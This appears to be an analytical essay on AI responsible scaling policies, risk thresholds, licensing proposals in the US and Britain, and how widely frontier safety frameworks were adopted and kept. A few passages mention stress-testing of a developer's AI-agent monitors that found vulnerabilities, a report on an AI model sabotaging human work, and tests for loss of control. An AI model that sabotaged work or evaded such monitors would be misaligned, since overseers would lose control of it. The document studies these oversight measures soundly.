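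The history of other industries partly supports Campos. He said he knew of no field that had greatly strengthened its safety framework within five years, and that aviation had done so over decades, after many crashes. The NRC took seven years after Three Mile Island to settle its goals. Anthropic rewrote its policy after 13 months, but a company can change a voluntary document much more easily than a government can change a law. Critics also complained that some of Anthropic's later changes weakened the policy.

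Hubinger was right that prominent supporters did not call the first policies sufficient. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano claimed only that Anthropic's policy meaningfully reduced risk by making protective measures more urgent and a pause more likely if those measures were late. But Anthropic had said it aimed to require safeguards "appropriate to a model's potential for catastrophic risk". Campos could reasonably ask how the company knew its safeguards were appropriate when it said it was still working out how to measure biological risks.

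The two disputes are also closer than Hubinger suggested. His strategy relied on officials improving weak rules over time, which requires some way to tell how much risk the existing rules allow. Campos's proposed changes would have helped with this without doing much harm to Hubinger's plan, and someone who already believed that RSPs were insufficient had little reason to refuse them. Besides a new name, Campos wanted each RSP to open with a statement that its authors could not show it was sufficient, followed by a link to rules they thought would be sufficient. Companies could also promise to follow those stricter rules if every other large laboratory did so and governments permitted the agreement.

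### Later proposals for risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI took a position between the two sides in June 2024. They agreed with Campos that risk thresholds were better in principle. A company that sets one in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it took was acceptable. It can also apply the same limit to different dangers, whereas separate capability thresholds might allow much more risk from cyberattacks than from bioweapons without anyone noticing.

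But they thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable a basis for deciding whether a company could train or release a model. A strict limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates. They therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. The NRC uses its goals in a similar way.

Some regulators set firmer numbers. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries treat a risk between two such limits as tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as reasonably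 practicable, which usually means until further safety measures would cost grossly more than they were worth.

Two limits suit uncertain estimates better than one, but the estimates in the bioweapons example are too uncertain even for two. The two British limits differ by a factor of 100, while the highest and lowest results in the example differ by a factor of more than 700. A developer could honestly produce one estimate in the forbidden range and another in the acceptable range from the same evidence. Until the estimates improve, a numerical threshold for AI is more useful for showing a company's assumptions than for deciding whether the company may continue.

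Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. This is not a technical question, because it requires weighing a model's benefits against its dangers, which often fall on different people, and deciding how much companies should spend on making the model safer. Koessler and colleagues considered regulators the most legitimate decision-makers, but encouraged companies to start experimenting in the meantime.

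In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. OpenAI used the term "risk thresholds", but defined them by what its models could do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that capability thresholds were still the most common kind in companies' safety frameworks. Sixteen companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the wording allowed them to use capabilities instead of likelihoods.

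*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests testing any such threshold by whether several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. In 2026, Anthropic recommended that developers across the industry provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. This comes closer to a risk threshold than Anthropic's 2023 policy did, because it concerns the likelihood of harm, but it would probably still fail the test. One evaluator might consider an extra risk of one in 1,000 significant while another would accept one in 100, the same disagreement that Campos had found hidden in the word "unlikely".

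## Licensing as the alternative in the United States and Britain

Koessler and colleagues thought regulators had the best claim to decide how much risk from AI was acceptable. Licensing would let regulators make and enforce that decision by requiring developers to get a public authority's permission before training or releasing certain systems, much as drug companies need approval before selling a medicine. American senators were already discussing AI licences, a stricter option than voluntary policies, in May 2023, four months before Anthropic published the first RSP.

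### The American proposals

Altman made the best-known proposal at the Senate hearing of 16 May. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reported that he suggested a new American or global agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker all supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Blumenthal told reporters afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs".

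In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the most careful account of how licences might work. It distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one, and gave several reasons why a deployment licence might not be enough. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Developers use new models internally and test them on small groups, so it is often unclear when deployment begins. And a company might never release a model, but use it to produce inventions and sell those.

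To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of risks and incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. Such licensing would be unusual, but it has precedents. In the United States, the builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

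Anderljung and colleagues thought licences made sense only for the highest-risk activities, once there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They did not recommend licensing the models of 2023. Their proposal was conditional, like an RSP, but the state would set the condition. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, although the paper says that contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

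Others wanted to move faster. Jason Matheny of RAND, whom Anderljung and colleagues quote, called for a licensing regime under which the most capable models "can't be freely shared around the world" and need guarantees of security before deployment. The paper also cites a January 2022 American poll in which 52% of respondents supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later one in which 70% did.

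In September Senator Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley published an outline for a law. It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

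The senators went further than Anderljung and colleagues in one respect, by proposing licences for models like GPT-4, which was already on the market. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* "wholeheartedly" endorsed licences for such models. The senators' outline also covered deepfakes, election interference and children's safety. It required a company to run a testing programme, but Blumenthal and Hawley did not specify which results would make the company lose its licence, the question that mattered most to people worried about catastrophe.

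They also left unclear whether a company needed the licence before it started training. Daniel Colson of the Institute for AI Policy assumed that it did, praising "licensing requirements for training and deployment" in The Fashion Law's *As Governments Focus on AI, U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Framework*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that lawmakers would have to define key elements before anyone could license AI companies properly. Critics of Anthropic's voluntary policy made much the same complaint about ASL-4.

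### Labour's licences and the government's white paper

The British government had chosen a different course before the opposition asked for licences. On 29 March 2023, as the pause letter was making headlines, it published a white paper on AI regulation. Inside Privacy's *UK Government Adopts a Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation* reported that the government planned no new AI legislation and no new regulator. Existing regulators would follow a set of principles, at first without a new legal duty to do so. In *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*, Donelan (2023) said this would let the government respond quickly to advances in AI and "intervene further if necessary".

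In June Lucy Powell, a Labour spokesperson, called for a ban on developing advanced AI tools without a licence. According to Fox News' *Experts warn artificial intelligence could lead to 'extinction'*, she compared the idea to the regulation of medicine and nuclear power, and said she was most concerned about the lack of rules on how companies built, managed and controlled large language models. Her licence would have been stricter than ordinary drug approval because it would have restricted development itself.

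The Spectator's *Labour’s AI attack strategy comes unstuck* (2023) mocked her for not sounding "fully up-to-date herself" in a radio interview about an arm's-length body that would issue the licences. The magazine wanted Labour to offer more than a promise to do better than the government. This criticism concerns Labour's preparation and doesn't settle whether licences were a good idea.

The UK Government's later response to the consultation on its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported its approach. OpenAI had therefore called for licensing in the United States while supporting a British plan that did not include it. The two positions are compatible, since the white paper left room for later legislation, but they suggest that Altman did not consider licensing urgent everywhere.

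### What Britain asked companies to do before Bletchley

In September 2023 Donelan asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. The request covered nine areas, beginning with "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) reproduces answers the company had sent in a letter dated 5 October. On 27 October, five days before the summit, the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* announced that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had published their policies.

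The same day, the UK Government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what a good policy might contain. Its section on responsible capability scaling follows the logic of an RSP and adds practical advice on preparing for a pause, such as warning customers that they might lose access.

The guide also includes several things that Campos had found missing from the first RSPs when he published his criticism two days earlier:

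- The thresholds limit the level of risk, and are specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one.
- After adding safeguards, the company assesses how much risk remains. It might accept that risk only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", the standard used in other British industries.
- The company tells the authorities when a model reaches a threshold, and again before deployment.

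In a later section, British officials described something close to a licence application. Before a training run, a company would tell the authorities how much computing power it planned to use and where, share evidence from smaller models, and justify why the run did not pose an unacceptable risk. A licensing agency would want much the same information, but British officials could only read it and had no power to refuse permission.

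The guide "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted", and it leaves companies to judge which practices apply to them. Some of the authorities that were supposed to receive the information did not exist yet. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced an AI Safety Institute the day before the guide was published, and its job would be to examine and test models, not to license them.

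In a government survey of nine countries, the share of people who wanted independent experts to test powerful AI ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore. The public seemed ready for something firmer than voluntary disclosure, though people who wanted tests may not have wanted officials to be able to block a product.

### Voluntary policies and licences compared

The table shows the main differences between the 2023 proposals. The last column is based on the assumption that the licence proposed by Anderljung and colleagues covers development as well as deployment.

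| | RSP | British guide | Blumenthal and Hawley | Anderljung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company | The company, after informing the authorities | An oversight body | A regulator |
| What the developer must show | That safeguards are ready, once its tests reach a limit | That the risk is within a limit it chose | That it runs the required programmes | That it meets official safety standards |
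| What the rules restrict | Training and release | Training and release | Covered models, at an unclear stage | Training and release |
| Who inspects | Mostly the company | The company and outside evaluators | The oversight body | The regulator and outside experts |
| What follows a breach | Criticism from staff and the public | Criticism from staff, the public and officials | Official enforcement and private lawsuits | Publicity, fines or loss of the licence |

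On paper, an RSP restricts more than a simple deployment licence would, because it can stop training as well as release. But a company faces no legal penalty for breaking it.

Suppose that partway through training, a model gives novices useful but patchy help with planning a biological weapon. The developer's staff estimate a 20% chance that the finished model will cross the company's bioweapons threshold, and the company's security would not be good enough for a model that did.

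Under a typical RSP, the company could finish training because the model had not crossed the threshold. If the final test results were clearly bad, the company would have to withhold the model and stop developing similar models until its security improved. If the results were ambiguous, the company would decide what they meant.

A company that followed the British guide would probably have set a lower threshold as a buffer, and the patchy results might already have crossed it. The company would then tell officials and propose safeguards. If the officials objected, the company might listen, but it could legally carry on.

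The outcome under Blumenthal and Hawley's outline is harder to predict. The oversight body could audit the company and might discover the poor security. But a company with well-run programmes could argue that it met every condition of its licence, whatever its model could do. Victims could also sue, which deters ordinary harms but is much less useful after a pandemic that costs more than the company is worth.

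With a development licence of the kind Anderljung and colleagues described, the regulator could have refused to let training begin until security improved. After training, the response would depend on the assessed risk:

- If the tests found no severe risk but left considerable doubt, the developer might restrict who could receive the weights and monitor the model closely for perhaps 12 months.
- If the model could help design vaccines but also predict which pathogens would escape them, the developer could release it only with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users.
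- If it could design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and order its manufacture, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it.

A licence does not improve the tests, so a regulator would see the same patchy results as the company. But it could respond differently to doubt. If it required evidence that the chance of a model being dangerous was below 5%, the model in the example, with a 20% chance, would fail. If it refused permission only when tests clearly showed danger, it would approve the model, as the company would have done.

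### The case against licensing

Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* argued soon after the May hearing that Altman's proposal "isn't ready for prime time". The proposal was open to suspicion because the head of a leading AI company was asking the government to create a barrier that his rivals would have to cross. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety staff more easily than small ones. A licence that cost $5 million to obtain would add 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run but 50% to the cost of a $10 million one.

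Setting the threshold high enough to exempt smaller training runs would remove much of this burden. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested subsidies for smaller developers. To keep companies from capturing the regulator, they proposed involving many interest groups in writing the rules, rotating officials between roles, and making them wait before taking jobs in the industry. These measures would reduce the risk of capture but not remove it, because a regulator that depends on companies for information can come to see problems as they do. Still, that risk is an odd reason to prefer RSPs, under which the company is its own regulator. A captured agency would be worse than an RSP mainly because its approval would reassure people more.

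The objection about open models is harder to answer. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, gave Anderljung and colleagues feedback on their paper and then argued publicly that strict licensing would concentrate power in a few companies. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot check who uses them, prevent users from removing safeguards, or withdraw the model. A licence that required any of these would therefore in effect ban open release above the threshold.

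Supporters of licensing can reply that this effect is intended, since a model that could help cause a pandemic should not be available to everyone. But the British guide said that open models have significant benefits, including for safety research, which may sometimes outweigh the risks. Much depends on whether the threshold covers only dangerous models or, as Blumenthal and Hawley proposed, any model as advanced as GPT-4. An RSP avoids the problem because it binds only the company that adopts it, but for the same reason it cannot stop a less careful company from publishing a dangerous model.

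Governments in 2023 also had few people who could judge a safety case for a frontier model. Anderljung and colleagues considered this a serious problem, because officials who know much less than the companies are easier to capture and worse at enforcing rules. They proposed investing in recruitment before imposing strict rules. Britain's AI Safety Institute offered one way to do that, since its staff could learn to test models before Parliament decided whether to give anyone the power to block them.

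The last objection is that regulators are slow. At the growth rate cited by Pilz and colleagues, the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about 18-fold in two years, so a rule that takes that long to write could be badly out of date when it takes effect. Anderljung and colleagues feared that acting too early would lock in the wrong rules, and they wanted technical experts to help update the requirements regularly. Companies can change an RSP faster than regulators can change a rule, whether to update it or to weaken it.

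Together, these objections make a good case against licensing every advanced model in 2023, but a much weaker case against preparing to license the most dangerous ones. Anderljung and colleagues took roughly that position.

### Where the proponents of RSPs stood

The people who devised RSPs did not defend them as a better alternative to licensing. Christiano wrote in October 2023 that the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to provide voluntarily, and that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. He thought governments that shared his view of the risk might require extra protective measures before anyone trained a model larger than existing ones. Some of those measures could take a long time to develop. He did not call this a licence, but a developer would have needed to satisfy the government before training such a model.

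Karnofsky also wanted stricter rules than companies would choose for themselves. He cautiously supported a moratorium passed by Congress, which would have been stricter than anything a company had offered in an RSP.

Christiano expected RSPs to make regulation easier by showing officials what worked. In its version of the argument, which METR still hosts, ARC Evals addressed the objection about expertise. Once several companies had tried out their policies, it said, governments would have "existing practices to start from, and people to hire". ARC Evals added that outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had imposed on themselves. This is plausible, but it brings back a milder danger of capture. Officials who learn the subject from company policies, and hire the people who wrote them, may find it natural to let scaling continue until a test result gives them a reason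 to stop it.

### What became of the licences

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready for Congress by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). AGORA's entry for the outline, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, still lists it as not enacted, based on a copy collected in September 2024.

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Because the bill would require developers to take part rather than to pass, it would give officials more information about a dangerous model but not clearly the right to refuse it. In June 2026 Amodei said he wanted the government to be able to block the deployment of unsafe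 AI, a power that Altman had proposed to the Senate three years earlier.

In Britain, Labour came to power in July 2024, and its first King's Speech promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. This was vaguer than Powell's proposal because it mentioned requirements but not licences. The lawyer Toby Bond, in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, thought the party's approach remained unclear. In December 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* was still making the case for regulation to a Labour government that was investing in AI infrastructure and encouraging businesses to use AI. By October 2026, neither country required a licence to train or release a frontier model.

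## Whether voluntary policies became an industry norm

Without licences, the plan behind RSPs depended on companies adopting them voluntarily and improving them over time. In September 2023, Anthropic was the only company with one.

### What the proponents predicted

ARC Evals, which became METR, wrote that month that it was "realistic to hope" for three developments:

- Within a few months, more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong first RSP.
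- Outsiders would then compare, criticise and stress-test the policies while developers learned from following them, and the policies would improve.
- At some point, more than one developer would have a strong and practical policy that it had tested in use.

ARC Evals gave a rough deadline for only the first of its hopes and did not define "reasonably strong". Its five components of a good policy (limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability) are the fairest standard available because ARC Evals chose them.

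Hubinger wanted as many labs as possible to publish an RSP. He had heard positive signals from companies other than Anthropic and thought that enough pressure might persuade them. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, he argued that governments are very good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of the players have committed to safety standards and the other 20% are "charging ahead recklessly". He did not offer the 80% figure as a forecast, but it can serve as a benchmark.

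A public policy can put pressure on a company because employees can ask why a rival has promised more, and critics can point out what is missing. This only works if outsiders can tell whether the company has kept its promises, and if an unfavorable comparison hurts it, for example by losing it recruits or the goodwill of officials. Comparison can also weaken a policy, since a company whose rivals have promised less may decide it has promised too much.

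### The first adopters and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI published a trial version of its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared these two policies with Anthropic's that August. All three set capability thresholds and described conditions for halting deployment and development. The first hope therefore came true on time, if a trial version counts as an adopted policy. Whether the policies were reasonably strong is more debatable, since Anthropic's still did not define ASL-4.

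The larger expansion began on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included the three companies that already had policies, as well as Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The terms, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), called for each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

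The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This promise was essentially a conditional pause, but each company would choose its own thresholds and could change its approach if it publicly explained why.

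Four more companies joined after Seoul: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. The British government last added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page on 7 February 2025, days before the French summit. The table shows how many companies had published a framework at each stage. The count just after the deadline comes from METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

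| Date | Companies with a framework | New since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 | Anthropic |
| May 2024, before Seoul | 3 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Soon after the February 2025 deadline | 11 of 20 signatories | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (draft only) |
| December 2025 | 12 of 20 signatories | Nvidia |

Ten of the original 16 signatories had published something by the time of METR's post-deadline list, counting xAI's draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other four had published nothing.

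On 19 February, The Midas Project (2025) concluded that most of the 16 companies had not fully kept the promise. It named Meta among them, although Meta had published a framework. The Midas Project's test was stricter than METR's because it checked each framework against everything the company had agreed to in Seoul, while METR recorded whether a framework existed.

### The companies without a framework

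The six signatories of the Seoul commitments still missing from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* in December 2025 were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. None of the 12 frameworks METR counted came from a Chinese company. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, which graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June, reported that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers that had never signed the commitments, had none either.

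DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had signed Chinese commitments that ask companies to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". According to METR's summary of a Carnegie Endowment article, these mirror the Seoul commitments. Chinese companies had therefore adopted the language of the norm without adopting company policies to match.

The Future of Life Institute warned against reading too much into this. Binding rules require Chinese companies to register their algorithms and assess security before release, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, so they may have less reason to make voluntary promises. But the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addressed frontier risks, which makes the existing rules a poor substitute for an RSP. Its reviewers described leaving the matter entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

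By December 2025, 60% of the Seoul signatories had published a framework, well short of Hubinger's 80%. Even that figure overstates adoption across the industry, because the signatories had volunteered. Adding DeepSeek and Alibaba to the total lowers the share to 55%. Five of the nine companies in the institute's index, or 56%, had a framework.

Counting all companies equally may be misleading, however, because a missing policy matters more at a company building the most capable models. The four companies the institute described as racing hardest toward the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) all had frameworks. Judged by these four, Hubinger's hope for wide adoption looks much closer to being fulfilled, at least in written policy.

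### What the frameworks have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) checked the 12 frameworks for nine elements. The table groups the elements under the five components that ARC Evals recommended in 2023.

| ARC Evals' component | Element METR looked for | Frameworks that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 |
| Protections | Safeguards on deployed models | 12 of 12 |
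| | Protection of model weights | 11 of 12 |
| Evaluation | Timing and frequency of tests | 9 of 12 |
| | Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 of 12 |
| Response | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 |
| | Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 of 12 |
| | A process for updating the policy | 12 of 12 |

The elements found in every policy are mostly the easiest to promise. METR counted an intention to set up oversight, so a company could be credited with accountability without giving anyone the power to overrule its executives. The rarest element, drawing out a model's full capabilities, is more demanding and affects all the others. If testers underestimate a model, its test results may never reach the threshold that should trigger better safeguards or a halt.

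Only six companies had conditions for halting both deployment and development: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They were also the only ones with all nine elements. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment only, Magic and Nvidia had conditions for halting development only, and Cohere had neither.

Conditions for halting development are the part of an RSP that comes closest to a pause. All three of the earliest policies contained them, but only five of the nine later ones did. All 20 signatories had promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control, but only eight had published their own conditions for halting development.

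METR recorded whether an element was present but did not grade its strength. Policies that use similar terms can differ widely. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind gives no figure. None of these definitions settles how likely such a harm may be before the company has to act, the question Campos raised in 2023.

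More numbers would not necessarily fix this. METR noted that xAI's framework relies on quantitative benchmarks much more than most, the kind of precision Wasil had wanted. But the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to the decision whether to release the model. One of its reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

### Outside scrutiny and the 2026 index

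Outsiders compared and criticised the policies, as ARC Evals had hoped. Besides METR's two comparisons and The Midas Project's tracker, the risk management group SaferAI published ratings, and the Future of Life Institute had reached the fourth edition of its index by July 2026.

Some of the scrutiny went beyond reading documents. In March 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage human work. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This is close to the stress-testing METR predicted when it was called ARC Evals, though METR helped carry it out and needed Anthropic's cooperation.

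The policies also changed quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. Four of them appeared between February and May 2026. Outside critics had trouble keeping up. When the institute published its index in July, the grading sheets still cited version 3.2, which Anthropic had replaced in May.

For the index, a panel of seven experts graded each company's safety framework. Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Among the companies with no framework, Z.ai and Alibaba got a D−, partly because they had dedicated safety teams, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

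The graders were not neutral about the 2023 debate. The institute had organised the March letter and consulted one of the panellists, Stuart Russell, before writing it. Another panellist, David Krueger, had disputed Hubinger's claims about evaluations. People more sympathetic to the companies might have given higher grades, but the panel's specific complaints are easier to check against the policies than its grades are.

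Several of those complaints concern accountability, an element METR found in every framework. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind had no mechanism for auditing its framework and had not made clear which internal body could stop a release without executives' approval. Meta's framework gave its board no power over deployment decisions. The panel also found that companies rarely set numerical thresholds, which makes it hard for outsiders to know what evidence should trigger stronger safeguards. That uncertainty weakens the public pressure that was supposed to improve the policies.

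The panel's most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic had replaced its commitment to pause with a commitment to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors were doing. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's updated framework also allowed the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier versions.

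Only seven months earlier, METR had found conditions for halting development in all four companies' policies. But METR asked whether a policy contained any such condition, while the panel judged how firmly the policy bound the company. Anthropic and Meta had also rewritten their policies between the two assessments.

One reviewer said that, for all the developers, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". The industry moved towards the competitor clause in ARC Evals' template, but not necessarily towards the accompanying duty to warn the authorities. OpenAI promises to publicly acknowledge any adjustment it makes because of competitors, but it told the institute that no written policy required it to notify any outside body about serious incidents or dangerous capabilities.

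The last of ARC Evals' hopes, that more than one strong policy would be tested in use, has only partly come true. The leading companies have used their frameworks for years, but the panel's best grade was a B−, and its reviewers thought the policies had become less firm about stopping.

### A low standard or a rising one

Critics can object that a norm of publishing rewards companies for having a document, which encourages them to publish the least demanding one that will satisfy people. Cohere, for example, counts as one of the 12 companies with a published policy. In Seoul it promised a framework focused on severe risks, with thresholds and a commitment to stop, but METR found neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting in the framework it published. The risks it covers include malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. These are real harms,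 but most are far less severe than the catastrophes that RSPs were meant to prevent.

ARC Evals expected developers not pushing the frontier to need much simpler policies, so a short framework is not a failure in itself. It becomes a problem if officials treat all 12 documents as equivalent, or if a leading company cites the weakest one to justify loosening its own.

Supporters can reply that pressure has made some policies stricter. METR's December 2025 comparison listed only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks for Meta. In April 2026 Meta published a new version of its policy that also covered loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Meta would first test whether a model had the minimum capabilities to contribute to such a scenario, then give it harder and more realistic tasks. It would also consider how inclined the model was to behave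 dangerously, which goes beyond the capability evaluations that Hubinger thought developers could already run in 2023.

The Meta example is progress, but it does not show that standards are rising across the industry. Meta still disclosed no performance thresholds for chemical and biological risks, and it was one of the four companies that the panel said had retreated on pausing. Companies seem more willing to test for additional dangers than to commit to stopping when they find one.

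It is also unclear what kind of pressure changed Meta's policy. Critics had been asking for more, but the institute connected the fuller frameworks of 2026 with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. If Meta was preparing for those deadlines, its new policy is evidence that regulation works, but little evidence of whether voluntary comparison does.

### How much credit the 2023 advocacy deserves

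Eight of the 12 frameworks METR counted appeared between the Seoul summit and the weeks after its deadline. Summit diplomacy is the most likely reason the policies spread so quickly beyond the first three companies, because governments had set the deadline and companies had publicly promised to meet it. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) described the Seoul agreement as building on the consensus at Bletchley.

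The governments seeking commitments at Seoul needed something specific to ask for. The Seoul commitments combine thresholds, safeguards and a promise to stop if the safeguards are inadequate, which is much closer to ARC Evals' template than to the March letter's request for an immediate halt. METR has an interest in claiming that it introduced the concept in 2023, but the order of events supports the claim. The advocates probably deserve more credit for the form of the policies than for the number of companies that adopted them.

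The influence of voluntary policies is easiest to see before the Seoul summit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published detailed policies soon after Anthropic did, while advocates were urging others to follow, although no agreement required them to. But both companies had responded to the British government's request for their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, so peer pressure was not the only influence on them.

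By 2026 the law had visibly influenced these documents. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it maintains alongside its RSP, covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California's law on frontier AI uses almost the same figures. Anthropic says its RSP uses "catastrophic risk" in a different sense, for dangers as extreme as a threat to human existence. The framework's scope therefore follows the law, while Anthropic decides for itself what to promise in the RSP, where it loosened its commitment to pause.

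Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the institute's index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. The adoption record gives that reading some support. The Seoul commitments carried no penalty, and only one of the nine signatories that lacked a proper framework at the deadline published one in the following ten months.

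## Whether companies stopped when their conditions were met

The case for RSPs depends on the prediction that a company will stop at the point it named in advance. Nobody could test this in 2023 because no company had reached such a point. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each treated a model as having crossed one of their thresholds, and both had halted some of their work. But they mostly responded to the thresholds by adding safeguards, and most of the halts had other causes.

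### How Anthropic handled its thresholds

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards while the evidence on bioweapons was still unclear. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The company released Claude Opus 4 with these already in place and did not have to stop. Anthropic later wrote that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible at a reasonable cost.

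This counts in favour of RSPs, since ARC Evals wanted companies to have safeguards ready in time and to pause only if they didn't. Karnofsky, who was advising Anthropic on its policy, believed the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on these subjects without something like an RSP. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. He was unsure whether the result justified so much effort, and thought the policy's effect on information security was mixed, partly because staff were confused about what the ASL-3 security standard required.

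Anthropic had also relaxed that standard in the same month. Until then, its security had to stop all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. According to Anthropic, version 2.2 of the policy no longer required it to stop any sophisticated insider, or any insider whom a state had compromised. The company called the revision minor, but it is unclear whether Anthropic would have met the earlier standard on time.

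In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the most precise threshold in its 2023 policy, five tasks that tested a model's autonomy, before that threshold had stopped anything. The replacement was a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic had decided that these abilities, at the level it originally set, did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

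Anthropic also reviewed how well it had followed its own rules in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin described in the policy. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The safety margin matters much more than the three-day delay, because without it a company may not learn that it should stop until it has already trained a dangerous model.

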